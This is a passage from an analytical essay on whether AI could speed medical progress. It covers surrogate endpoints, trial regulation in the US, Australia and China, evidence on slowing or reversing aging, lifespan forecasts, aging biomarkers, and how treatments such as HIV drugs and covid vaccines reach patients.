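Faster endpoints also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. About 92% of blood cancer approvals used short-term surrogate endpoints, compared with about half of solid tumour approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7–23%. An AI boom that left slow endpoints in place could therefore produce many drugs for fast-moving cancers and few for diseases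 that take decades to develop.

But surrogates have also misled doctors badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular beats were more likely to die. A trial of about 1,500 patients then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. Both suppressed the irregular beats as expected, but over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

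Bone density failed in a similar way in a trial published in 1990. Women with osteoporosis took fluoride for four years, and the density of their spines rose by 35%. They had no clear reduction in spinal fractures and suffered more fractures elsewhere, because the new bone was dense but weak. For most other osteoporosis drugs, density predicts fractures quite well. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as an endpoint. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, a slow official process and a lack of funding for work that would benefit every company, but the fluoride trial is also a good reason for some caution.

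AI could improve surrogates by combining data from many old trials, if the companies that own the data shared it. It could also make bad surrogates more dangerous, because a system that searches millions of molecules for the one that most improves a marker may find one that changes the marker without helping the patient, as fluoride did. The more thoroughly the system searches, the more the result depends on how closely the marker follows the disease.

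### The United States, Australia and China

Before a first human trial, American rules require the FDA to review the application and an ethics committee at the hospital or research centre to review the plan. When a trial has dozens of sites and no federal funding, each site's committee may review the same plan. After phase 3, the company sends the FDA its full results, and the agency's scientists check the data and the manufacturing before they decide whether to approve the drug.

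Australia relies mainly on an ethics committee to review the science and safety evidence for early trials. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan. People in the industry told Teslo that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. Drugs still need phase 3 trials and a full review before they go on sale.

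China also reviews applications quickly and requires companies to commit to starting their trials within 12 weeks. Hospital researchers can begin their own small trials of some advanced treatments, such as gene therapies, with less oversight. By 2024, China accounted for 39% of newly registered trials worldwide, more than any other country. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says phase 1 trials take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. American officials have a political reason to emphasise this gap, since they are using it to argue for reform. Even closing it completely would save only about 15 months of a ten-year process.

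The US government began a series of reforms in 2026. In June, FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) clarified how little manufacturing data a first trial needs, which the agency says could save companies 6 to 12 months. In September, FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. Officials are also considering a rule requiring each trial with several sites to use a single ethics committee.

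A more radical programme, called SURPASS, would test trials without separate phases. A trial might start with a few patients, add more as evidence of safety built up and drop weak doses, with researchers analysing the data throughout. Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, reports that the winning teams will get five years of support. The programme's manager sees no reason why it can't halve the time trials take and cut their cost to a tenth. Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, adds that the department is considering ending the traditional phases. Halving the time would be a much larger gain than the early-stage reforms offer, but the teams have yet to show they can do it. One reason for doubt is that the nine biologics that mostly skipped the gap between phases 1 and 2 still took almost eight years.

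The FDA may struggle to carry out these reforms. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025. On 1 December 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change of temporary leader, and some analysts expect no permanent one before President Trump's term ends. Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to discover drugs faster than the approval system can process them. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies entering trials, a number the system can handle. Several thousand would need far more reviewers, hospitals and volunteers, although AI could do some of the reviewing.

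### Would regulators ask less of AI-designed drugs?

So far, companies have tested AI-designed drugs such as rentosertib and zasocitinib in ordinary clinical trials. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery. The agency judges a drug by the evidence about that drug, regardless of how it was discovered.

Amodei argues that the rules were a response to drugs that barely work and often cause serious side effects, and that regulators could drop some of those rules once drugs are clearly safe and effective. The law firm Cooley argues in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) that using AI within the FDA's existing process can't remove the delays that process creates.

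Regulators are already asking for fewer trials for all drugs. The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials before it approved a drug. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that approvals since 2017 have most often relied on one study, and warned that the evidence may be getting weaker. Under draft guidance from 2026, many drugs can qualify with one rigorous trial plus supporting evidence.

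Whether one trial is enough depends on what share of the drugs that reach it work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter phase 3 and half of them work. With the error rates used above, 400 of the 500 effective drugs will pass one trial, along with about 12 useless ones that look beneficial by chance. If regulators require a second successful trial, almost no useless drugs will get through, but only 320 effective ones will. Requiring just one trial therefore gives patients 80 more effective drugs and about 12 more useless ones, and saves years.

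If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial of each would pass 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. More than a fifth of the approved drugs would do nothing except cause side effects. AI would therefore justify lighter rules if it greatly raised the share of drugs that work. Regulators could check this from the trial record, which doesn't yet support lighter rules because companies that use AI have done no better in phase 2 than similar companies that don't.

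Unnecessary delays in approving good drugs also kill people. If a drug would prevent a million deaths a year, six months of unnecessary testing means 500,000 more deaths. Regulators tend to get more blame for the identifiable victims of a bad drug than for patients who died waiting for a good one. A disaster with an early AI-designed drug could also lead regulators to tighten the rules for all the others.

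The case for relaxing the rules is much stronger for patients who are likely to die soon than for healthy people. A woman with pancreatic cancer who will probably die within a year has little to lose from a side effect that appears after five years. Trials for patients like her are already among the quickest, because researchers don't have to wait long to see who survives. But a preventive pill that killed one in 10,000 users would kill 100,000 people if a billion healthy people took it, and a short trial would probably miss the danger.

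## Whether aging can be slowed or reversed

The largest estimates of the harm from delaying AI assume that AI will change how steeply death rates rise with age. Adult death rates now double about every eight years, and curing individual diseases cannot offset that rise. For 30-year-olds to live to 150 on average, cures would have to prevent about 499 of every 500 deaths at every adult age. For an average of 300, they would have to prevent all but one in about 230 million.

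If death rates stopped rising with age, people would typically live for many centuries, even without any further cures. Using Swiss death rates, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues calculated in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) that half of people would live at least another 1,759 years if they kept the death rate of a 30-year-old for life.

### Slower aging, repair and escape velocity

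A drug that slowed aging would make damage build up less quickly but would not repair the damage already there. Kuruc and Manley describe aging as wear on cells that outpaces the body's ability to repair it: failing mitochondria, shortened chromosome ends, lost stem cells, and clumps of protein. The drug would have to act on several of these processes at once, and people would probably take it for decades.

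Repair means removing that damage, so that an old heart or kidney works like a younger one. Scientists would need to know which kinds of damage matter, fix them in billions of cells without causing cancer, and repeat the treatment as the damage returned.

The difference between slowing and reversing aging matters most to people who are already old. The table shows how many more years people could expect to live if their death rates doubled every 16 years instead of every eight from now on, or if one treatment gave them the death rate of someone 20 years younger and they then aged normally.

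| Age now | Ordinary aging | Aging at half speed | One repair worth 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46 | 48 |
| 70 | 14 | 19 | 30 |
| 85 | 6.5 | 8 | 18 |

*Expected years of life remaining, using the death rates from earlier sections.*

Halving the speed of aging would be a historic medical achievement, but it would give an 85-year-old only about 18 more months of life. It would prevent only about one in 50 adult deaths in its first year, because each person's risk of dying would start at its current level and then rise more slowly. An argument that attributes most deaths in a given year to delays to transformative AI therefore needs revision.

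Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The biologist de Grey (2004) gave an early statement of the idea in *Escape Velocity*. He was responding to a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair predicted a modest gain in lifespan, of perhaps 30%, and the bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass. On this view, the first treatments only need to keep people alive until better ones arrive.

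Under the doubling rule, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each birthday. To cancel that out, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by more than 8% a year. The world's age-standardised death rate fell by about 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2023, so progress would have to be more than five times as fast.

Amodei's tenfold acceleration would be enough while it lasted. A century of progress at the recent rate would cut death rates by almost 80% and add about 18 years of life. If that progress took only ten years, people would gain almost two years of life for each year that passed. But they would go back to aging normally unless research kept up that pace afterwards. Each new generation of treatments would also have to treat the damage the last one couldn't, and some of that damage might only become dangerous at ages nobody has yet reached.

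### Drugs and diets in mice, monkeys and dogs

The best evidence that a drug can slow aging comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. The program tests each drug in genetically varied mice at three laboratories at once, so a fluke in one laboratory is easy to spot. In 2009, it reported results for rapamycin, which transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection. The mice began treatment at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The age by which 90% of them had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

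When the programme later gave younger mice a higher dose, median lifespan rose by 26% in females and 23% in males. Adding the diabetes drug acarbose raised the gain in males to about 34%. Most drugs the programme has tested have done much less. Resveratrol, a compound in red wine that caused great excitement in the 2000s, had no effect. Neither did metformin on its own, although researchers have long planned a large trial to test whether it slows aging in people.

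Laboratory mice mostly die of cancer, and rapamycin suppresses tumours, so some of the drug's benefit in mice may come from preventing that one disease. Results in people have been modest. The placebo-controlled PEARL trial tested low weekly doses for 48 weeks in just over 100 healthy adults, and the drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the trial's main endpoint. A related drug, RTB101, looked promising in a phase 2 trial but did not reduce respiratory illness in a phase 3 trial of about 1,000 older people in 2019. Neither PEARL nor the phase 3 trial could show whether the drugs lengthen life.

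Eating less extends the lives of many laboratory animals, and two American teams spent decades testing this in rhesus monkeys, which can live for 40 years. University of Wisconsin researchers cut calories by about 30% for half of their 76 monkeys. The monkeys on normal rations died at 1.8 times the rate of those on the restricted diet. The National Institute on Aging ran a similar study with 121 monkeys and found no difference in survival.

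The teams later compared their data. The Wisconsin control monkeys ate as much of a sugary diet as they liked, while the institute's got measured portions of healthier food. The Wisconsin study may therefore have shown mainly that overeating shortens life. The restricted monkeys were healthier in both studies, but the results give little reason to expect a large gain in people who already eat sensibly. They also fit a worrying pattern in which the treatments that work best in short-lived animals do less in long-lived ones.

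Dogs age about seven times as fast as people, share their homes and get many of the same diseases. The company Loyal is testing LOY-002, a daily pill for older dogs, against a placebo in more than 1,000 pets. Its drug for large breeds is still in early development, according to *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026), a company announcement from November. The Dog Aging Project, an academic study, is giving rapamycin or a placebo to several hundred middle-aged dogs for a year and will follow them for two more. The LOY-002 and rapamycin trials are well designed, but as of late 2026 neither has reported whether the dogs live longer.

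### Making old cells young

Partial reprogramming is the leading candidate for repair. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes turns an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, which can then become any kind of tissue. Doing this fully inside an animal would make cells lose their specialised identity and form tumours. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on only briefly, in the hope that a liver cell, for example, will become younger but remain a liver cell. Many researchers leave out the gene most closely linked to cancer and use the other three, known together as OSK.

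The first results came from mice with progeria, a genetic condition that resembles very fast aging. Researchers switched the four reprogramming genes on for two days and off for five each week. Median lifespan rose by 33%, according to *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*, a review of the field. But treatments for progeria may be correcting that disease rather than slowing normal aging. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy* notes that mice bred to carry the four genes have shown weaker benefits when they age normally, and that the genes can be toxic. It suggests that delivering the genes with a virus works better.

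The most striking result in normal mice came from the company Rejuvenate Bio. *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes* (Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports that male mice given OSK at 124 weeks old, an age few mice reach, lived a median of about 18 and a half more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice. That is a 109% increase in remaining lifespan, but only about 7% in total lifespan. The gain is impressive for a treatment given so late in life, but the study was small and the company has a stake in the result, so it needs repeating.

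Nobody knows how long rejuvenated cells stay young. *Age reprogramming*, another review, describes early experiments in which the effect lasted only a few days. In a later experiment, mice with progeria received a single two-and-a-half-week treatment at two months old. They lived 15% longer, and their bones, lungs and kidneys were still in better condition six months after the treatment ended.

The first human trial began in 2026. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that the company Life Biosciences had treated the first of up to 12 people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors inject the eye with a harmless virus that carries the OSK genes, and patients then take the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that the company had results for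 three people by October.

None of the three patients had a serious side effect in the first 56 days. In two of them, vision improved noticeably at 28% or more of the points on a standard eye test, according to Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration*. The trial hasn't yet shown that the treatment caused these improvements, because it has no placebo group. The test asks patients to press a button when they see a faint light, and people often do better with practice. Scores in damaged parts of the eye also vary from one sitting to the next. The safety monitors have agreed to triple the dose.

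The eye is also an unusually easy place to start. It is small and fairly sealed off from the rest of the body, and the targeted nerve cells don't divide, which lowers the risk of cancer. The company has also reported benefits in mice with liver disease, where cells divide quickly. But rejuvenating a whole person would mean getting the right dose to the heart, brain, blood vessels and immune system, and a dose that rejuvenates one organ might cause tumours in another.

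### Could people live to 150?

Amodei thinks his compressed century of biology could double the human lifespan to 150. At Davos in January 2025, he called this "not at all crazy" and suggested it might take five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He supports the claim with three comparisons.

The most prominent argument for another doubling of life expectancy is that it would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. But much of that gain came from saving children. If one child in four dies at about age one and the rest live to 55 on average, life expectancy is about 41. Saving all those children raises it to 55, even though adults live no longer than before. In a rich country today, where about one child in 200 dies before age five, saving them all would add less than five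 months.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) reports that in Switzerland, average lifespan rose by about half a year with each year of birth between 1900 and 1938. Lower death rates before the age of 20 accounted for 58% of the gain, and lower death rates after 60 for only 21%. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the paper forecasts gains of about a fifth of a year per year of birth. None of these generations is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100 in any of the 23 rich countries studied. The forecasts extend past trends, so they can't allow for a breakthrough against aging, but they show that the old source of gains, falling death rates among the young, is almost exhausted.

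Women's life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country rose by about three months a year for 160 years. Another century at that pace would add 25 years, for a total of around 110, well short of Amodei's 150. He gets that figure by assuming that life expectancy will double again, which would mean adding twice as many years as in the last century. He admits that slowing aging is a different kind of problem from preventing childhood deaths, but he argues that long trends always combine many unlike advances, so human science would probably have found some way to continue this one. This gives a reasonable ground for hope without identifying the advance that would do it.

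Amodei also points out that some turtles live for 200 years. Kuruc and Manley add better examples. Naked mole rats stay healthy about ten times as long as most other rodents, and healthy lifespans differ more than a hundredfold among mammals. A group of opossums isolated from predators evolved within a few thousand years to age more slowly. These animals show that no law of nature sets the human lifespan at 80. But their bodies differ from conception because many genes changed over many generations, and a treatment would have to produce a similar effect in adults. Human bodies also repair themselves much better than mouse bodies do, so evolution may already have made the easiest improvements.

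The third comparison is with drugs that, Amodei says, lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% with few ill effects. The top of that range is well above what rapamycin achieved in the American mouse programme. If people who would otherwise live to 80 gained the full 50%, they would live to 120. For people to reach 150 through slower aging alone, death rates after age 30 would have to double only once every 28 years. No drug has slowed aging nearly that much in any mammal.

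Living to 150 may be possible in principle. Efimov and colleagues estimated how long people would live if medicine fixed every cause of aging except the mutations that accumulate in the body's cells. Scientists have no practical way to reverse these mutations, because each cell has a different set. In the model, a mutation sometimes kills a cell, and a person dies when a vital organ has lost too many. The liver would last thousands of years because it replaces its cells, but the brain and heart mostly can't, which limits the median lifespan to between 146 and 194 years.

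This makes a lifespan of 150 years look possible, but only after medicine has solved nearly everything else. The model also leaves out mutations that cause cancer or leave a cell alive but working badly, so the real limit could be lower. Replacing lost neurons and heart cells could raise it. Living for many centuries would require some form of this replacement, which is far beyond what doctors can do today.

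### Olshansky's argument and the replies

S. Jay Olshansky, the demographer who estimated the effect of eliminating major diseases, predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024, he and three colleagues published a paper in *Nature Aging* arguing that radical life extension, which they defined as a gain of about three years in life expectancy per decade, is implausible this century. They looked for gains of that size in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest.

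Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990, but the gains were getting smaller, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from UIC, Olshansky's university. At current death rates, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys born in the places studied will reach 100. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of today's major causes of death, which agrees with the doubling rule.

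According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity website Lifespan.io, the paper estimates that death rates would have to fall by 20% to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5% to raise men's from 82 to 83. The doubling rule gives about 8% in both cases, so the figure for women looks too high.

*The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) found that death rates in different countries converge between the ages of 95 and 100. The age at which they converge has barely changed in three decades, although far fewer people now die young. Medicine seems to have helped many more people reach extreme old age without changing their risk of dying once they reach it.

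Most of the paper's critics accept its data. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the paper shows life expectancy won't rise by more than another decade without breakthroughs against aging, but gives no reason to think such breakthroughs implausible. He is right on the second point, because past death rates can't show the effect of a kind of medicine that nobody has yet received. Olshansky's position is milder than the paper's title. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on aging to break through it.

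Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. He says the paper changes nothing, since both men always agreed that it would take a breakthrough for him to win, probably by the middle of the century. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) similarly argues that human lifespan only looks fixed because doctors treat diseases one at a time. Treatments that slow aging in animals raise their maximum lifespan as well as the average.

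Another reply is that gains in life expectancy have slowed only a little in the regions where people live longest. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the leading regions, life expectancy was still rising in the 2010s by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Most of the slowdown was elsewhere, and it was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. This suggests that the slowdown had more to do with poor health in middle age than with a biological ceiling. But at the 2010s pace, even the leading regions would gain only about 21 years for men and 12 for women in a century.

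Olshansky's evidence supports the delay argument in one way and weakens it in another. It makes any forecast of much longer lives harder to believe. But if ordinary medicine is running out of ways to help the very old, a treatment for aging that only AI could find would save people nothing else would have saved.

### Testing a treatment for aging

Like other preventive drugs, a drug for aging would be slow to test in healthy people. *Company Develops Drug That Allegedly Slows Biological Aging in Dogs* (Spooky, 2026) says that human trials would take decades and that few companies will pay for them. A trial would take that long to find out whether people live to 150, since today's 60-year-olds won't reach that age until the 2110s, but it could detect a fall in death rates sooner. If 10,000 people aged 65 joined a trial and half of them got a drug that halved the speed of aging, the result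 would be clear in about seven years, by the formula for counting deaths. If the drug slowed aging by a fifth, which is a more realistic hope for a first attempt, it would take more than 11 years.

Researchers rarely get a new kind of treatment right the first time, and if each trial takes seven years, five in a row would take 35. Amodei therefore thinks the field's most important need may be a reliable biomarker of aging, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is working. He also concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without knowing it.

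The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks. Small chemical tags on DNA, called methyl groups, appear and disappear in regular patterns as people grow older. A clock measures these tags at hundreds of sites, usually in blood, and combines them into an estimate of age. The first clocks were trained to match people's age in years, so a perfect one would only reproduce an age that was already known. Newer clocks are trained to predict death or the pace of physical decline, and they distinguish between people of the same age who have different risks.

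Prediction alone isn't enough. Grey hair predicts death quite well, but dyeing it saves nobody. A biomarker that could replace a long trial would have to meet four conditions:

- It gives nearly the same answer when a laboratory tests the same blood twice.
- It predicts death and disease better than age, smoking, blood pressure and other simple facts do.
- It changes when people take a treatment that lengthens life, and doesn't change when they take a useless one.
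- The size of the change forecasts how many deaths the treatment prevents, across several treatments that work in different ways.

Existing clocks partly meet the second condition and have trouble meeting the others. When researchers tested the same samples twice, several well-known clocks gave ages three to nine years apart, although better statistical methods have since reduced the error. Different clocks can also give conflicting results for the same treatment. CALERIE, an American trial, assigned about 220 healthy adults either to eat normally or to cut their calories for two years, and the second group cut them by about 12%. One clock showed that this group was aging 2–3% more slowly, while two others showed no change, and nobody will know which was right until many of the participants have died.

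Reprogramming alters the same chemical tags that aging clocks measure, so a treated cell may look young on a clock even if it works no better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Amodei asks for biomarkers that would resist this. As with other surrogate endpoints, the danger would grow if AI searched for whatever changed the measurement most.

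AI could make rapid progress on the first two conditions. UK Biobank, for instance, recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed them since, collecting blood samples, scans and death records. An AI could combine thousands of proteins, images of the heart and brain, and measures of strength or memory into a much better predictor than any current clock. A measure built from many organs would also be less likely to mislead than one built from chemical tags alone.

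The last two conditions require treatments known to change how long people live, and no such treatments exist for aging. Researchers could start with stored blood from old trials of statins and blood pressure drugs, which do prevent deaths, and check whether a new biomarker would have predicted the results. But a biomarker that worked for heart drugs might fail for reprogramming. Bone density, for example, predicted the benefit of most osteoporosis drugs but not of fluoride. Animal experiments could provide another partial test. A mouse study takes about three years, and killifish live only about six months, so AI could run many rounds of experiments and learn which early changes go with longer lives. Researchers would still have to show that the same changes matter in people.

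Scientists also disagree about what they are trying to measure. In a survey of experts that Kuruc and Manley cite, fewer than half agreed moderately or strongly that the field has a good understanding of the basic mechanisms of aging. Funding has been scarce too, with the part of the US National Institutes of Health that studies those mechanisms receiving $390 million of the agency's $45 billion budget in 2022. Because the field has been so neglected, it may still have easy discoveries left, which is a better reason for optimism about AI than the trend in life expectancy.

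Companies can test treatments for aging against specific diseases without waiting for a biomarker of aging. Life Biosciences is testing its treatment against glaucoma, where doctors can measure vision within weeks, and other companies could do the same with failing kidneys, weak muscles or scarred livers. If one approach restored several organs in separate trials, old people would benefit long before anyone had proved that it slowed aging. But the benefits would arrive one disease at a time, because each disease would need its own set of trials.

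## Getting treatments to the people who would otherwise die

Before an approved drug can save many lives, factories have to make it in bulk, someone has to pay for it, and health workers have to find the people who need it. Those people then have to take it, sometimes for the rest of their lives. For HIV drugs, all these steps took about two years in the United States and well over a decade in much of Africa.

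### HIV and hepatitis C

The FDA approved the first protease inhibitor, a new type of HIV drug, in December 1995. Combined with older drugs, protease inhibitors could suppress the virus for years. Most Americans sick with HIV already had a diagnosis, a clinic and some way to pay. US deaths from HIV fell 62%, from about 43,000 in 1995 to 16,500 in 1997.

HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, far beyond what African health services could afford. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. The Global Fund, which pools donors' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started work in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR followed in 2003. Clinics then had to test people who felt well and train nurses to do work that doctors did in rich countries.

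The UN estimates that annual AIDS deaths worldwide rose to a peak of roughly two million in about 2004, then took another ten years to halve. More than ten million people died of AIDS between 1997 and 2004, when effective treatment already existed. The price of treatment took five years to fall, and funding arrived two or three years after that. Building up staff, testing and supplies took most of the following decade.

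American deaths involving hepatitis C fell only 35%, from about 19,700 in 2014 to 12,700 in 2022, even though pills that became available from December 2013 cure more than 95% of patients, usually in 12 weeks. The first of these pills, sofosbuvir, cost $84,000 a course in the United States, and many insurers would pay only for patients whose livers were already badly scarred. Many infected people also had no symptoms and didn't know they needed treatment.

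WHO estimates that by 2022 only 36% of people with hepatitis C worldwide had been diagnosed and 20% had been treated, although generic courses cost less than $100 in some countries. Egypt did much better. Its government negotiated low prices, screened about 50 million people in seven months from October 2018, and treated those who had the virus. Delivery can therefore be very fast when a government pays for a cheap cure and looks for patients. Deaths fall more slowly, because a badly scarred liver can still develop cancer after the virus has gone.

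### Lenacapavir and weight-loss drugs

Poor countries sometimes no longer have to wait years for a new drug. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, and UNAIDS (2026) puts its effectiveness at 96% or more. CSIS's *The Lenacapavir Partnership and the Evolution of U.S. Foreign Assistance* reports that the United States and the Global Fund announced a plan to supply it in December 2024, six months before the FDA approved it for prevention. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) reports that Zambia and Eswatini launched it on 1 December 2025, less than six months after that approval.

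The quantities are still small. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) reports that by July, nine African countries had received about 192,000 doses, or 14% of what they planned to give in 2026, and that nearly 66,000 people had started the injections. Eswatini ran short and set aside 10,000 doses so that people who had started could get their next injection. Mozambique ran short of the drug and of supplies for the blood samples it uses to confirm that patients don't already have HIV.

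If 2% of those 66,000 people would otherwise have caught HIV each year, the injections would prevent about 1,300 infections a year, or one in a thousand worldwide. The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026) sets a target of reaching three million people by the end of 2028. Reaching many more will probably depend on generic manufacturers. Six of them are expected to begin large-scale supply in 2027, according to Pharmacally's *Partnership Capital Fuels Lenacapavir’s Surge into the HIV Prevention Frontlines*.

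Politics can also limit access to treatment. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that, because of a dispute between the two governments, the United States has not offered a bilateral health agreement to South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country. South Africa is still getting lenacapavir and expects to give more injections in 2026 than any of the other eight countries.

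GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, have had the opposite problem, with huge demand and a high price. In a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease who were overweight or obese, 4.3% of those on the GLP-1 drug semaglutide died over about three years, compared with 5.2% on a placebo. The FDA had approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017. Yet in December 2025, WHO warned that fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit from GLP-1 drugs would have access to them by 2030. Patents on semaglutide were due to expire in India, China and Brazil in 2026, which should bring the price down. But a low price won't keep people on the drug. In one large American study, almost half of patients with diabetes and about two-thirds of those without it stopped within a year.

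### Covid vaccines

Manufacturers made covid vaccines sooner and in larger quantities than any earlier vaccine. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many deaths the vaccines prevented by 8 December 2021, using a model of the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China.

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated after one year | Deaths prevented (millions) | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people |
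|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 8.0 | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 4.2 | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 7.4 | 22 |
| Low | 4% | 0.2 | 3 |

People in high-income countries received about 14 times as many COVID-19 vaccine doses per person as people in low-income countries. Each dose prevented almost twice as many deaths in the richer countries, presumably in part because their populations are older. The international vaccine programme COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and WHO aimed for 40% everywhere. Meeting WHO's target would have prevented about 200,000 more deaths in low-income countries, more than doubling the number prevented there. Rich countries bought much of the early supply, some manufacturers delivered late, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Many people also refused the vaccine.

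Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved overall differ by a factor of eight. Watson and colleagues estimate 19.8 million in the first year, or 14.4 million using officially reported covid deaths. The USC Schaeffer Center estimates about 2.4 million in the first eight months, based on observed excess deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) covers almost four years and gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

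The estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread as it did in 2021, although many governments relaxed their restrictions that year because people were vaccinated. Their model gives 31.4 million deaths in a year without vaccines, about five times as many as in the pandemic's first year. The delta variant was more dangerous than the original virus, but people and governments facing that many deaths would surely have taken more precautions. The 19.8 million figure is therefore probably too high.

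Ioannidis and colleagues criticise earlier studies for relying on strong assumptions without accounting for the uncertainty. Their result depends heavily on their estimates of how deadly covid was at each age, and Ioannidis has long put that risk lower than many epidemiologists do. The protection that vaccinated people gave to others explains little of the gap between the two estimates. Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection, and that is still six times the lower estimate.

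### Do medicines generally reach the people who need them?

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use. Drug development is slow and cumbersome, he says, but once a drug exists, it generally reaches patients. He contrasts this with nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the technology worked but regulation and public fears held it back.

Childhood vaccines are his best evidence. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination programmes prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, including 94 million from measles. Even this success took a long time. American regulators licensed the first measles vaccine in 1963, but in 1980 only about one in six of the world's infants received one.

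| Treatment | First available | How far it had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Modern blood pressure pills | 1958 | 23% of people with high blood pressure had it under control in 2024 |
| Measles vaccine | 1963 | About 17% of infants in 1980 and 73% in 1990 |
| Combination HIV treatment | 1996 | Half of people with HIV in 2016 |
| Hepatitis C cures | 2013 | 20% of infected people in 2022 |
| Covid vaccines | 2020 | About a third of people in low-income countries had at least one dose after three years |

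*Rounded figures, mostly from WHO and UN estimates. They are worldwide except for covid vaccines.*

High blood pressure is the most serious counterexample to Amodei's claim. Around 1.4 billion adults have it, and 44% of them don't know. The pills cost very little and have been available for more than 60 years. But someone has to measure each person's blood pressure, adjust the dose, and persuade a patient who feels fine to take a pill every day. The claim holds best for treatments that are cheap, need only a few doses and require no diagnosis. It is much weaker for chronic diseases without early symptoms, which include the main causes of heart attacks and strokes.

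Amodei is more cautious about poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies. He names corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse treatment as obstacles. HIV treatment took about 20 years to reach half of those who needed it, so AI's health benefits would have to spread at least twice as fast for his guess to be right.

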